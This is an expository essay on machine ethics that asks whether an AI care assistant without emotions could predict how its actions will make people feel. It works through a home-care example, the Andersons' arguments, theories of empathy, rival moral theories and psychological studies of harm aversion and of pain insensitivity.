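# Predicting How Actions Will Make People Feel: What Moral Reasoning by Machines Requires Short of Empathy

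## What does it mean to predict a feeling without sharing it?

Machine ethics is the part of AI research that tries to make machines treat people in ethically acceptable ways. Most acts that matter morally leave somebody feeling better or worse, so to act well, an agent usually has to know beforehand how the people affected will feel. Humans get much of this knowledge with the help of their own emotions, which a computer program may not have. Computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who did much to start the field, suggested in *Machine Ethics* (2007) that a program might manage without emotions.

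### Omar's tablets

Omar is 81. His home-care assistant is a program with a microphone, a speaker and a link to his pill dispenser. According to the dispenser, he has skipped his heart tablets for three days. The assistant can tell his daughter Lena now or talk to Omar first.

Either choice will change how someone feels. If the assistant calls Lena, she will probably be frightened, and Omar may feel that a machine has informed on him. If it talks to Omar first, he may be embarrassed, or glad of the chance to explain that the tablets make him dizzy. Lena may find out later and be angry that nobody told her. If Omar's heart gets worse in the meantime, he will also suffer physically.

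The Andersons worked on a similar case. Their prototype EthEl reminded patients to take their medicine and decided when a refusal was serious enough to notify an overseer, most likely a doctor. The inputs they list are when the patient should take the medicine, how much harm missing it could cause and how soon, and how much benefit the patient could lose and how soon. They don't list how the patient would feel on learning that the machine had reported him.

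### Recognising, predicting, sharing, caring

There are four different things the assistant might do about Omar's feelings, and ordinary talk of empathy runs them together.

Suppose Omar snaps at the assistant when the dispenser chimes. If the program classifies the snap as irritation, it has recognised a feeling he has now, from the evidence of his voice and words. When the assistant predicts a feeling, that feeling does not exist yet, and which feeling arises depends on what the assistant does. Lena is not in the room, and the assistant has to compare a future in which it calls her with one in which it waits. Only one of these will happen, so it can never check its forecast for the other. An affective consequence of an action is a change it brings about in what someone feels. Psychologists call predicting such feelings, one's own or another person's, affective forecasting.

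"Affect" is the general word for felt states that are good or bad for the one who has them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that many researchers use it as an umbrella term for emotions, moods and other pleasant or unpleasant states. Omar's shame when Lena rings is an emotion because it is sudden and about something, while his low spirits all month are a mood. Pain is an edge case, since some schemes count it as affective but not as an emotion. It should count here, because an assistant that tracked Omar's embarrassment but ignored his chest pain would serve him badly.

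Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, though people argue about the definition. Walle and Dukes (2023), in *We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence*, gave 175 affective scientists five descriptions of valence to choose from, and 79% chose "a subjective feeling of good or bad". But when the same scientists rated each description out of 100, two others averaged about 40. One defined valence as how well something fits a person's goals, and the other as a tendency to approach or avoid. Pleasantness and fit with goals can conflict. If Omar's tablets make him dizzy, skipping them may feel better but still work against his goal of staying alive. Pleasantness is the sense that matters for predicting feelings, but an assistant that considered nothing else would serve him poorly.

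Valence also leaves out much of what a person feels. Walle and Dukes describe a clinician who registers only that a terminally ill patient feels "negatively", concludes that the patient is depressed about the prognosis, and so misses the patient's anger and guilt about past choices. Shame and fury would both be unpleasant for Omar, but he may want the matter kept quiet if he is ashamed and an apology if he is furious. Researchers also disagree about whether a state can be pleasant and unpleasant at once. Lena's might well be both, since she may feel relieved that somebody told her and hurt that her father did not.

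The word "empathy" has no single agreed definition. The psychologist Daniel Batson found eight in use. Of these, *An emotion-differentiated perspective on empathy with the emotion specific empathy questionnaire* identifies two common ones, knowing another person's internal state and feeling the same emotion as that person. Engineers also define empathy in various ways across the 59 articles covered by *Empathic and Empathetic Systematic Review*.

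Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels, whether or not one feels it too. Recognising Omar's irritation and predicting his humiliation both count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* gives the example of someone who infers that a woman is sad from her diagnosis of depression and a general knowledge of what depression is. The person making the inference need not feel anything. The name "cognitive empathy" may be misleading, as the entry suggests, because "empathy" implies knowing from the inside how things are for someone. How a person works out the feeling may matter. Spaulding, Svetlova and Read, in *The Nature of Empathy*, describe two methods. One can theorise, by applying what one knows about people in general and about this situation in particular, or simulate, by imagining oneself in the other's place and ascribing to the other whatever one finds one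 would feel. A program without feelings seems able to theorise, at least in principle. It is harder to make sense of such a program simulating, because simulation reuses the simulator's own responses.

Affective empathy is feeling something like what Omar feels, because he feels it. A person who panics in a panicking crowd, without any awareness that the panic comes from the others, has only caught an emotion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes separately as emotional contagion. Some philosophers also require the shared feeling to be about the same thing. If Omar is ashamed at having been caught out, and Lena is unhappy because her father is ashamed, then on this strict view she is not sharing his shame, because his feeling is about the tablets and hers is about him. Psychologists generally take affective and cognitive empathy to be at least partly separable, as *The Development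 and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)* reports. This gives some encouragement to anyone who hopes to build one without the other, but not much, since the people in whom psychologists have separated them all had feelings of their own.

Empathic concern is caring about another person's welfare and being moved to act on it. It does not require sharing the person's feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a detached recognition that the other person is suffering might be enough to cause it. Sharing feelings does not guarantee concern, either. Nurses and carers sometimes suffer from compassion fatigue, and someone overwhelmed by shared distress may focus on their own distress instead of the other person's, a reaction psychologists call personal distress.

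Spaulding and colleagues describe a study that shows how much the difference matters. Adults and schoolchildren watched a video about a woman and her two children, who had been injured in a car accident, and could then offer to help them. Adults who reported sympathy (another name for empathic concern) or showed it on their faces tended to help more. Children whose faces showed personal distress tended to help less. Evidently, feeling bad when someone else feels bad does not lead people to help, or at least not by itself.

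Whether the assistant could have empathic concern depends on whether concern must be felt. Spaulding and colleagues say that sympathy requires one to evaluate the other's state and form a motivational attitude toward it. A program that ranks its options partly by how much each would hurt Omar does roughly that. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats concern as an emotion, in which case a weight in a ranking is at best a substitute. In an interview in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Leigh Anderson remarked that only a sentient being would care what happens to it. She was explaining which beings have moral standing and did not discuss caring about others. Still, if a machine that feels nothing cannot care about its own fate, it presumably cannot feel concern for Omar's either and has only the weight in its ranking.

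### What the Andersons claimed

Many people doubt that a machine could be a moral agent because it lacks consciousness and free will. Many would add that it lacks emotion, which they think a being needs in order to appreciate the feelings of others. In their 2007 reply to this objection, Anderson and Anderson agree that acting morally requires sensitivity to the suffering of others. They also agree that in human beings this requires empathy, which requires having felt similar emotions oneself. But they write that a machine might still be trained to take suffering into account in its calculations "without having emotions itself".

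The claim is modest, since it is only that nobody has shown this to be impossible, not that it can be done. The Andersons support it by pointing out that people often get so carried away by emotion that they fail to follow their own principles. That is true, but it is weak support, because something can mislead people and still be necessary, as eyesight is for driving.

They had also set aside the hardest part, which is gathering the information an ethical decision needs. They treated this as a separate problem from the decision itself, which was their subject. When they show how a program could follow utilitarianism, for instance, the pleasure or displeasure of each person affected is an input to the calculation, and they describe obtaining such inputs as a continuing challenge for AI research in general. So for Omar and Lena, the argument covers what the assistant should do once it has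 a forecast that Lena will be terrified and Omar humiliated, but not how it would get that forecast.

The Andersons have a cleaner answer to the worry about consciousness and free will. They distinguish doing the right thing from being morally responsible for it. Suppose talking to Omar first is the right action and the assistant does it. On their view, the assistant has acted correctly, provided it can also justify the action by citing an acceptable ethical principle that it follows. It need not deserve praise for this, or blame if it gets things wrong. Consciousness and free will matter to praise and blame, but a machine without consciousness or free will can still do what is right.

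The same argument does not show that emotion is irrelevant, as the Andersons recognize when they call the connection there "more complicated". Calling Lena would or would not humiliate Omar regardless of whether the assistant has free will. But the assistant has to find out whether the call would humiliate him in order to pick the right action, and it might need to be able to appreciate humiliation to do so.

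The Andersons restated the claim more strongly in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), which answers two critics who saw no good reason to build moral machines. The paper's eight authors replied separately and often disagree, so the restatement should be attributed only to the Andersons. They say that ethical robots should not have emotions, because it is better to follow an ethical principle than to be at the mercy of one's moods. But they think it is essential that such robots recognise the feelings of the people they deal with and handle those feelings properly. If a robot behaves unethically, they say, the people who designed and built it should be blamed.

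The 2019 version turns what was a possibility in 2007 into a requirement to attend to feelings and a prohibition on having any. It also changes the verb to "recognise", which fits a feeling that is already there. An assistant that could only recognise feelings would learn of Omar's humiliation after causing it. To handle feelings properly, the robot must foresee them, so the 2019 version needs prediction as much as the earlier one did, even though this is less clear from its wording.

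The Andersons also think it wrong to fool vulnerable people, including the elderly, into believing that a robot has feelings for them. Alejandro Rosas, a philosopher and one of their co-authors, thinks a care robot may mimic feelings without deceiving anyone, so long as it really does follow ethical principles. He reserves blame for the person who fakes friendliness to hide an intention to harm. An assistant that said "I'm worried about you, Omar" would presumably break the Andersons' rule but might satisfy Rosas. Neither view depends on how well the assistant predicts feelings. The Andersons would object to the sentence even if the assistant had correctly predicted that it would comfort Omar.

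### Three questions inside one claim

A cardiologist can predict what three days without tablets will do to Omar's heart without having heart failure. The question is whether a system that has never felt humiliation can likewise learn from evidence that Omar will feel humiliated and how bad it will be, or whether knowing this requires having been humiliated. It is a question about knowledge, and would arise even for someone with no interest in ethics.

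A system that predicts feelings would also need a way to represent them, and the Andersons' own work shows how easily a feeling can be left out. In one dilemma they studied, a patient has refused treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. In the Anderson and colleagues interview, Susan Leigh Anderson explains that the worker may not want to risk upsetting the patient. Yet the system she then describes scores each action, from −2 to +2, only for respecting the patient's autonomy, not doing harm, and doing good. The patient's upset has no score of its own, so somebody has to include it in one of the others before the program starts. Predicting how Omar will feel would take more than these three scores, and probably more than a single score for valence. The prediction might need to include what he believes Lena will think of him,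 whether he wants to manage on his own, and what he expects of the machine. The roboticist Alan Winfield, another of the Poulsen and colleagues group, thinks that an elderly person should be able to ask a care robot in advance what it would do if she forgot her medicine. If Omar had asked and learned that it would call his daughter, the call might hurt him less.

Predicting feelings accurately is not enough for acting well. A swindler may predict Omar's feelings very well, and may foresee that Lena will pay for almost anything once she is frightened. A devoted neighbour may misjudge how both of them feel and intervene clumsily despite meaning well. An assistant that perfectly predicted Omar's humiliation would still need something that made it treat the humiliation as a reason against calling Lena.

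## How much of moral reasoning depends on how others will feel?

Whether, and how strongly, Omar's humiliation counts against calling Lena depends on which moral theory one accepts. *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) treats accepting a moral principle as agreeing to ignore certain kinds of information when making moral judgements. Moral theories differ in how much information about feelings they allow, and in what other information they allow.

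### What each theory needs to know

Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one whose consequences are best for everyone's welfare. Hedonistic utilitarians, following Jeremy Bentham, take welfare to be pleasure and the absence of pain. If they are right, the assistant has to forecast how pleasant or unpleasant life would be for Omar, Lena and anyone else involved under each of its options. It also needs some cardiology, but only because a heart attack would hurt Omar and cut short whatever he might have enjoyed. Then it only has to add up the forecasts, which raises other difficulties. Sen and Williams object that utilitarians see persons as "locations of their respective utilities", with no more individuality than petrol tanks in a study of national petrol consumption.

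Some utilitarians value more in an experience than its pleasantness. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), compares their views with a rough algebraic analogy. Let x be how pleasant an experience is, and let y and z be other qualities it has. Bentham valued the experience at x alone. John Stuart Mill, who ranked some pleasures above others, in effect valued it at x × y × z, so an experience with no pleasure is worth nothing. G. E. Moore valued it at something more like (x + 1) × y × z, so a state of mind such as acquiring knowledge can be worth having even without pleasure. An assistant that followed Mill would have to forecast the other qualities as well as pleasure, and one that followed Moore would also have to value some experiences that it predicted would bring no pleasure.

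Preference utilitarians count what people want instead of what they feel. This usually makes little difference. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, guesses that his own selfish preferences agree with what would feel best about 90% of the time. One of his exceptions is a monk who fasts for two weeks. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his painful last illness because he wanted to think clearly. So for a preference utilitarian, a forecast that something will hurt is good evidence that the person does not want it, but the person's own wishes can override the forecast.

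Feelings also matter because Harsanyi counts only informed preferences, those a person would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. Omar may not want Lena to know something because he expects her to be furious. If she would actually be relieved, his informed preference may be that she should know, and working that out requires predicting how she will feel. Harsanyi also wanted to compare how satisfied different people are. He thought one could in principle infer this from psychological laws, but psychologists knew far too few of them, so one had to imagine what it is like to be each person. An assistant without feelings would presumably have to rely on such laws, which Harsanyi thought impracticable in 1992.

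An essay on the website Reducing Suffering recommends preference utilitarianism for machines in particular, partly because its author thinks it impossible to define pleasure and pain for arbitrary agents without referring to preferences. That may be a serious problem for someone designing a machine to look after every possible kind of mind, but it is much less so for Omar and Lena, whose pleasures and pains are ordinary human ones.

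W. D. Ross held that we have several separate duties, so he counted some facts, such as having made a promise, that utilitarians do not count for their own sake. Smart imagines a philosopher like Ross who agrees that one of two actions would have the better consequences overall but insists on the other because of a promise. If the assistant has promised Omar not to tell Lena, the promise is a reason for silence however anyone will feel. But Ross also recognised duties not to injure people and to help them, and nobody can carry out either without some idea of what will hurt or help people.

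Even a simple prohibition may require a forecast. As the essay on Reducing Suffering points out, nobody objects to lifting an arm and bending a finger unless there is a gun in the hand and a person in front of it. Many ordinary moral rules also use words such as "frighten", "torment" and "console", which mean making someone feel something. An assistant with the rule "never torment a patient" has to predict how its actions will make patients feel to know which ones would break the rule.

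T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in an essay in the Sen and Williams volume, holds that an act is wrong if rules that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Applying this test means comparing the complaints that different people would have. If care assistants could report every missed tablet to relatives, patients could complain of humiliation and lost privacy. If they could never report one, relatives could complain that nobody warned them while a parent fell ill. The strength of a complaint depends only partly on how bad that position feels, since a patient who never minded the loss of privacy could still object to it. Scanlon later specified that the reasons for rejecting a rule are those that people generally have in such a position. A contractualist therefore needs to know how patients usually feel about a machine that reports them, more than how Omar in particular will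 feel.

Kantians seem to need to know the least about how others will feel. Kant's best-known test is whether one could will the principle behind one's action as a universal law. Deceiving Omar fails this test even if it would make him happy, because if everyone deceived people in such cases, nobody would believe them. Smart thinks the test is plausible only if it concerns principles that a humane and benevolent person would like everyone to follow. That change would make feelings relevant, though he admits that Kant would have resisted it. But Kant also thought we have a duty to make other people's happiness one of our ends, which requires knowing what would make them happy. He left us a good deal of room to choose when and how to promote their happiness.

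Care ethicists such as Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings start from relationships between particular people, and they need more detail about feelings than almost any other moral theorists. A good carer attends to what Omar thinks he needs and notices how he responds. Sen and Williams remark that utilitarians and Kantians neglect a person's attachments, which are central for care ethicists. It matters that Lena, rather than a stranger, would hear about the tablets, and that she and her father have a history. It also matters whether the carer really cares, and predicting feelings can't provide that care.

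### Wrongs that nobody feels

Suppose the assistant sends Lena recordings of her father Omar's private phone calls. She listens with interest and tells nobody, and Omar never finds out. A perfect forecast of their feelings would show a small gain for Lena and no loss for Omar, yet most people would say the assistant had wronged him. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defends this reaction in *Death* (1970). He thinks it is a misfortune for a man to be betrayed by his friends and despised by people who are polite to his face, even if he never suffers from it.

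Nagel thinks that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, and that the unhappiness would make no sense if betrayal were bad only because discovering it hurts.

A hedonist could borrow an answer from Smart's discussion of sadists. If someone had given us an electric shock every time we tasted cheese as children, cheese would disgust us now even when no shock was coming. Betrayals often come out, and then they hurt, so perhaps we have learned to recoil even from the rare one that never will. This might explain why the recordings seem wrong, but not why Omar would have good reason to be upset if he learned of them, and Nagel's argument depends on his having that reason.

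Nagel's example of a brain injury is harder still for anyone who counts only feelings. The injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all his remaining desires. He does not mind his condition, and a daily record of his feelings would be very positive. But we pity him because of the person he was and could be now.

In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give its user any experiences he liked while he floated in a tank. Nozick thought we would have reason to refuse, because we want to do things, not just experience doing them. Smart had published a similar case the year before, in which an electrode operator does a full day's work and then goes home to a few hours of contented brain stimulation. Smart says a pure hedonist would have to regard a society of such people as the one we have been striving for. Yet most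 of us do not want to become electrode operators, even if we know we would be perfectly contented afterward.

Harsanyi gives two reasons why people do not want to live in a fool's paradise. The first, which a hedonist can accept, is that false beliefs lead to bad decisions. The second is that we want to be loved and respected in fact, not just to feel that we are, and a hedonist's theory cannot accommodate this wish. The difference could affect how the assistant treats Omar. It could falsely tell him every evening that Lena had rung to ask after him. If he would believe it and never find out, his evenings would be happier, and a forecast of his feelings would count in favour of the lie.

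Painless killing is less clear, because a hedonist can count the pleasures the victim would have had. He still has to forecast feelings, though they are ones that will never occur. Nagel also thinks death is bad because of what it takes away, but he counts more than pleasure. He thinks experience itself has positive value, so life can be worth living even when the bad things in it outweigh the good. Suppose Omar's remaining years would hold slightly more discomfort than enjoyment. If we leave Lena's grief aside, the hedonist would have to say that a painless death is slightly better for him, while on Nagel's view he might lose a great deal. Most people would also think it wrong to kill him against his will, whichever view was correct.

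### Feelings that should not count

Anyone who bases morality on satisfying wants has to say whether a sadist's pleasure makes up for any of his victim's pain. The political theorist Robert Goodin says that such cases keep embarrassing people who hold this view. Someone who knows only how much utility each person gets cannot tell a starving person's relief at a meal from a sadist's enjoyment.

Smart accepts the consequence. He imagines a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that other people are in torment and is delighted about it. Smart thinks this universe is better than an empty one. He says the idea repels us because we live in a world where sadists invariably do harm.

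Harsanyi was also a utilitarian, but in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he left antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice, out of the social total. In his 1992 paper he left out all "external" preferences, which are roughly those about other people's lives. This may exclude too much, since it seems to rule out Lena's wish for her father to get well. One could also deny that the sadist gains anything. *Evil pleasure* leaves that question open. It distinguishes a person's subjective satisfaction from his objective well-being, and the sadist may have only the satisfaction.

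A bigot's offence is a more everyday case of the same difficulty. Suppose Omar's neighbour is disgusted whenever a foreign nurse comes to the door. The assistant may predict the disgust correctly, but hardly anyone would think it a reason to send the nurse away. Sen and Williams describe a Mr A who does not want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. They think the second wish's greater strength does not make it morally more important, because what Ms B reads is outside his affairs. They also report a proposal by the economist James Mirrlees to ignore some such effects where A could just decide not to be unhappy. That test seems unreliable, since a lifelong bigot may be no more able to stop feeling disgust than Lena is to stop feeling afraid. It seems better to ask what the feeling is about, and whether that is any business of the person who has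 it.

Contentment can mislead in a different way. Sen and Williams point out that someone who lives under a harsh regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or the experience that would lead him to want it. Sen later wrote about people so used to deprivation that they had stopped complaining. Omar may be so used to seeing nobody that he would feel fine if Lena stopped visiting. An assistant that predicted this would be right about his feelings but wrong to conclude that her visits did not matter.

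All these exclusions make the forecasting harder. A single number for valence would be enough for Bentham, but hardly anyone else would accept it as sufficient. A system can ignore the sadist's pleasure and still count the hungry person's relief only if it knows what each feeling is about, and it can discount Omar's contentment only if it knows how he came by it.

### What people go by when they condemn harm

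In *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, Miller and Cushman (2013) suggest that people don't judge harmful actions only by imagining how the victim feels. The thought of punching your own mother in the face may be unpleasant because of her pain (outcome aversion) or because you recoil from the punch itself (action aversion). They cite an experiment in which people pretended to do violent things, such as firing a fake gun at an experimenter. Participants showed more physical signs of stress when they did these things themselves than when they watched someone else do them, although the potential for harm was the same.

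*Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes* (Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman, 2014) tested whether moral condemnation is linked to aversion to harmful actions themselves or to their outcomes. In the first experiment, 330 people rated on a seven-point scale how much they would be upset by harmless actions that look violent, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a retractable stage knife, and by witnessing painful events, such as someone stepping on broken glass. They then read six stories in which a person harms one individual to save several, and rated how wrong this was. Condemnation correlated about equally with the two kinds of aversion, at 0.35 for actions and 0.34 for outcomes.

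Rating knives and guns may have influenced the moral judgements that came straight afterwards, so the researchers went back to 93 people who had judged similar dilemmas two to three years earlier. Action aversion correlated with condemnation at 0.31 and outcome aversion at 0.18. In a statistical model that included both, outcome aversion contributed almost nothing (a coefficient of 0.01, against 0.32 for action aversion). In another experiment, 73 people rated only actions and another 73 only outcomes, among many filler questions. The correlations were 0.49 for actions and 0.15 for outcomes, though the difference was only just significant. A fourth experiment measured only action aversion, which correlated with condemnation at 0.31 even for dilemmas in which nobody stabs or pushes anyone.

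The final experiment used a fictional case in which John, who is terminally ill, asks Carl to kill him. One group rated how wrong it would be for Carl to do so in each of 23 ways, from giving him pills to shooting him in the head. A second group estimated how much John would suffer each time. A third rated how upsetting it would be to act out each killing in a film, with no possible harm to the other actor. Wrongness correlated at 0.68 with John's suffering and at 0.66 with how upsetting the killing would be to act out. Those two ratings hardly correlated with each other (0.13), and together they accounted for 79% of the variation in wrongness.

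Miller and colleagues conclude that aversion to the act influences moral judgement more than an emotional reaction to harm. Two of their experiments support this, but two others favour neither explanation. The people who rated John's suffering only estimated it, without saying how it made them feel. The researchers acknowledge that such estimates might enter moral judgement as plain information, without any felt aversion. This is close to what the Andersons hoped a machine could do, and here the estimates predicted moral verdicts as well as revulsion did. However, the people who made the estimates had feelings of their own and may have used them.

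Dilemmas that set one life against several pose another problem. Someone who hates to see suffering has a reason to spare the one and a reason to save the others, and an ordinary rating of wrongness cannot show both. Miller and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and Reynolds and Conway (2018), in *Not just bad actions*, tested it in two studies with 558 people. They used process dissociation, which gives each person two scores: U for the tendency to choose the best outcome, and D for the tendency to reject harm when U does not settle the matter. The method compares two sorts of dilemma. When the harm would not produce the better outcome, both tendencies lead a person to reject it, so the probability of rejection is U + (1 − U) × D. When the harm would produce the better outcome, only D leads to rejection, so the probability is (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the second probability from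 the first gives U, and D can then be calculated.

The usual measure can miss concern for victims. Suppose Ann has U = 0.2 and D = 0.5, while Ben, who minds suffering more, has U = 0.5 and D = 0.8. When harm would save more lives, each rejects it 40% of the time, so the measure gives them the same score. Reynolds and Conway found this kind of cancelling. With the usual measure, they got the same result as Miller and colleagues, but when they scored U and D separately, people with more outcome aversion scored higher on both.

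So both explanations seem to be partly right. In *The intrapersonal level*, Conway (2023) thinks the data fit a model in which each judgement draws on several processes, some more emotional and some more deliberate. Brain imaging also suggests that victims matter to moral judgement. In *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* (2017), activity in a network of brain regions associated with empathy predicted harsher condemnation, especially when a victim was harmed.

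People can recoil from a stage knife even though it is harmless. Cushman (2013) explains this with a distinction from machine learning. An agent can calculate an action's value from the outcomes it expects, using a model of what causes what, or it can store a value for the action itself, learned from experience, without representing what makes the action good or bad. If stabbing has always gone together with distress, it may come to feel bad even on stage. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (2020) offers some support. Among 36 people, those who more strongly rejected harming one person to help others also tended to rely more on stored values when learning to avoid hurting someone. The correlation was 0.37, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.05 and 0.62.

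If this is how the aversion arises, people who condemn a stabbing without thinking about the victim are still relying on what earlier victims felt. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest, like the philosopher Jesse Prinz, that empathy could matter for moral development without being necessary for moral judgement.

Aversions like these would not help the assistant much with Omar. Few people have learned to recoil from phone calls, and Miller and colleagues point out that doing nothing does not become aversive in this way. Yet a phone call may humiliate Omar, and silence may leave Lena frightened and angry later. When an action looks innocent, the assistant can find out beforehand that it will hurt someone only by predicting how it will make them feel.

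### Which version of the requirement survives

Only a hedonistic utilitarian can say that moral reasoning is just predicting feelings and adding them up. If he does, he has to approve of the secret recordings and the comforting lie about Lena's phone calls whenever he predicts that they will make people feel better overall. Some moral judgements don't need a forecast. If the assistant has promised Omar to keep quiet about something trivial, it can conclude that it should keep quiet without working out how anybody will feel.

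Nearly every moral theory still requires an agent that deals with people to predict their feelings in many cases. Even a Kantian assistant would have to do so when it tried to make Omar happy, and one that followed Ross could not avoid injuring him if it had no idea what would hurt him. An assistant that could not predict feelings might still keep its promises and tell no lies, but it could not tell whether a call to Lena would comfort Omar or devastate him, which it ought to know before calling her.

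## Can a system without feelings predict feelings?

To predict how her father would feel about being reported, Lena might imagine being 81 and having a machine call her own children about her, and notice that she hates the idea. An assistant without feelings would have no such reaction to notice. Whether it could still predict Omar's humiliation depends partly on how people make such predictions and partly on whether there is another way to make them.

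### Two accounts of how people do it

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman developed simulation theory in the 1980s. In Goldman's version, Lena pretends to have Omar's beliefs and wishes, lets her mind respond as if they were her own, notices which feeling results, and attributes that feeling to Omar. She also has to set aside her own opinions, such as her view that his heart matters more than his pride. Gordon thought she could skip examining her own feeling. In his version, she imagines being Omar, rather than being herself in Omar's position, and takes whatever seems humiliating from that perspective to be humiliating for him.

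On the other account, which philosophers call the theory-theory, Lena applies generalisations. She has learned that people dislike having their health discussed behind their backs, and that her father is prouder than most. Some psychologists think children build up such generalisations much as scientists do, and others think many of them are innate. Either way, Lena does not have to feel anything while she applies them.

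Goldman's favourite evidence was about predicting a feeling. In 1982, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two travellers, Mr Crane and Mr Tees, who both reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left only five minutes before he arrived. When asked who would be more upset, 96% of people chose Mr Tees. Goldman doubted that so many people knew a psychological law about missed flights, and thought they had imagined themselves in each man's place. He may be right, but anyone can now write down the law that a near miss hurts more than a wide one, and a program that had this law could give the same answer.

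Simulation would also have been easy for evolution to produce. In *Affective Facial Expression Processing via Simulation*, Vitale, Williams and colleagues (2014) quote Goldman and his co-author Chandra Sripada's point that it reuses "the same emotional apparatus" that already produces a person's own emotions. This is a good reason to expect simulation in animals that have emotions, but it doesn't help an engineer whose program has no such apparatus to reuse. Vitale and colleagues say that most programs for recognising emotions in faces work as the theory-theory describes, going straight from the face to a label.

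### Why simulation seems to rule out the assistant

The argument from simulation to the impossibility of a feelingless predictor goes roughly like this:

1. People predict what someone else will feel by imagining that person's situation and letting their own emotions respond.
2. This response is itself a feeling, if only a faint one.
3. A system without feelings cannot respond in this way.
4. So a system without feelings cannot predict what someone else will feel.

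The conclusion that a system without feelings cannot predict feelings follows only if there is no other way to predict them. Parents can judge a child's fever with the back of the hand because the hand can feel heat. A thermometer measures the fever more accurately without feeling anything.

The premises are doubtful too. Some of the best evidence for the first comes from people who have lost both an emotion and the ability to recognise it. A disease destroyed both amygdalae (small structures deep in the brain) of a woman known as S.M., who hardly ever feels fear and was bad at recognising it in faces. But in *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage*, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues (2005) found that she was not making normal use of the eyes. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear as well as other people did. Vitale and colleagues mention a patient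 with paralysis on both sides of the face who recognised emotions normally. This is a problem for the version of simulation in which we copy an expression with our own muscles and feel the result, but not for versions that don't involve the muscles.

Simulation can also mislead. *Social Projection of Transient Drive States* (Van Boven and Loewenstein, 2003) found that people who had just exercised, and so were thirsty, were more likely than others to think that lost hikers would suffer more from thirst than from hunger. Lena is not 81 and takes no pills that make her dizzy, so if she imagines herself in her father's place, she needs some generalisations to correct for these differences.

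The second premise assumes that a simulated feeling has to be felt. Vitale and colleagues built a program that simulates in much the way Goldman and Sripada describe, but its design does not require the simulated feeling to be felt. The program first translates Omar's expression, y, into the same expression, y′, on a standard face that serves as the program's own. It then draws a likely internal state, x, from the probability distribution P(x | y′) and uses P(y′ | x) to generate the expression that would go with x. If the generated expression does not match y′, the program tries again. The researchers call the space of possible states "phenomenological", but x is a list of numbers.

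Their program starts from an expression already on someone's face and stops before naming the emotion. To predict Omar's humiliation, a program would have to go from his situation to x, and it could only learn that connection from people who have been in such situations. So the question is how much a predictor can learn about an experience from other people.

### Judging pain without having felt it

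Some people are born unable to feel physical pain. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested how well such people judge the pain of others. According to the neuroscience blogger Neurocritic (2006), in *Misery and Empathy*, the twelve patients all had a rare hereditary disease of the small nerve fibres that normally carry pain signals. They did not wince or pull away when the researchers pricked them, pinched them hard, or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees to their limbs and faces.

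The patients and a larger group of ordinary people rated, from 1 to 10, how painful various events would be, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. They also judged from people's facial expressions how much pain they were in. Finally, they watched home videos of accidents, such as a skateboarder landing on his back or a gymnast falling from the horizontal bar, and rated how much each one hurt. The videos did not show the victims' faces or include their cries.

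The patients' ratings of other people's pain did not differ from the control group's on the list of painful events, and the patients did about as well with faces. But they rated the pain in the accident clips significantly lower, varied more among themselves, and found the clips less upsetting.

This is probably because the patients had less information about the gymnast's pain. They could learn from other people how bad dentists' drills are, and anyone can see a grimace, but they had to work out how much the gymnast's fall would hurt from the fall itself. The experiment shows only that the patients disagreed with the controls, since nobody had asked the gymnast. Still, it would be surprising if the people who had never felt pain were the better judges.

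Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy also saw more pain in others, but this was not true of the controls. Danziger and colleagues conclude that someone who cannot feel pain may greatly underestimate it in others, especially when there are few emotional cues, unless they have enough empathy to make up for this. This is discouraging for the assistant, because the patients seem to have made up for the missing feeling with a readiness to have other feelings. With only twelve patients, however, we can't rule out that the more empathic ones had paid more attention to people in pain and learned more about it.

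A later experiment by Danziger and two other colleagues supports the idea that the patients were using other feelings. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes how 13 patients and 13 controls lay in a brain scanner and watched body parts being injured and faces in pain. The insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex became active in both groups. Many researchers had taken activity there to mean that observers were running their own pain circuits, which can hardly be true of people who have never felt pain. Danziger's team thought it might reflect how upsetting the sight was. The patients may have drawn on grief or rejection, which they had felt and which involve the same regions. In the patients alone, higher empathy scores also went with more activity in areas that people use to take someone else's perspective, so the patients were perhaps working out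 what the controls could sense more directly.

People born without a limb seem to do something similar when they see an injury to the limb they lack. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, they infer the pain instead of matching it to a part of their own body, but the sight still distresses them.

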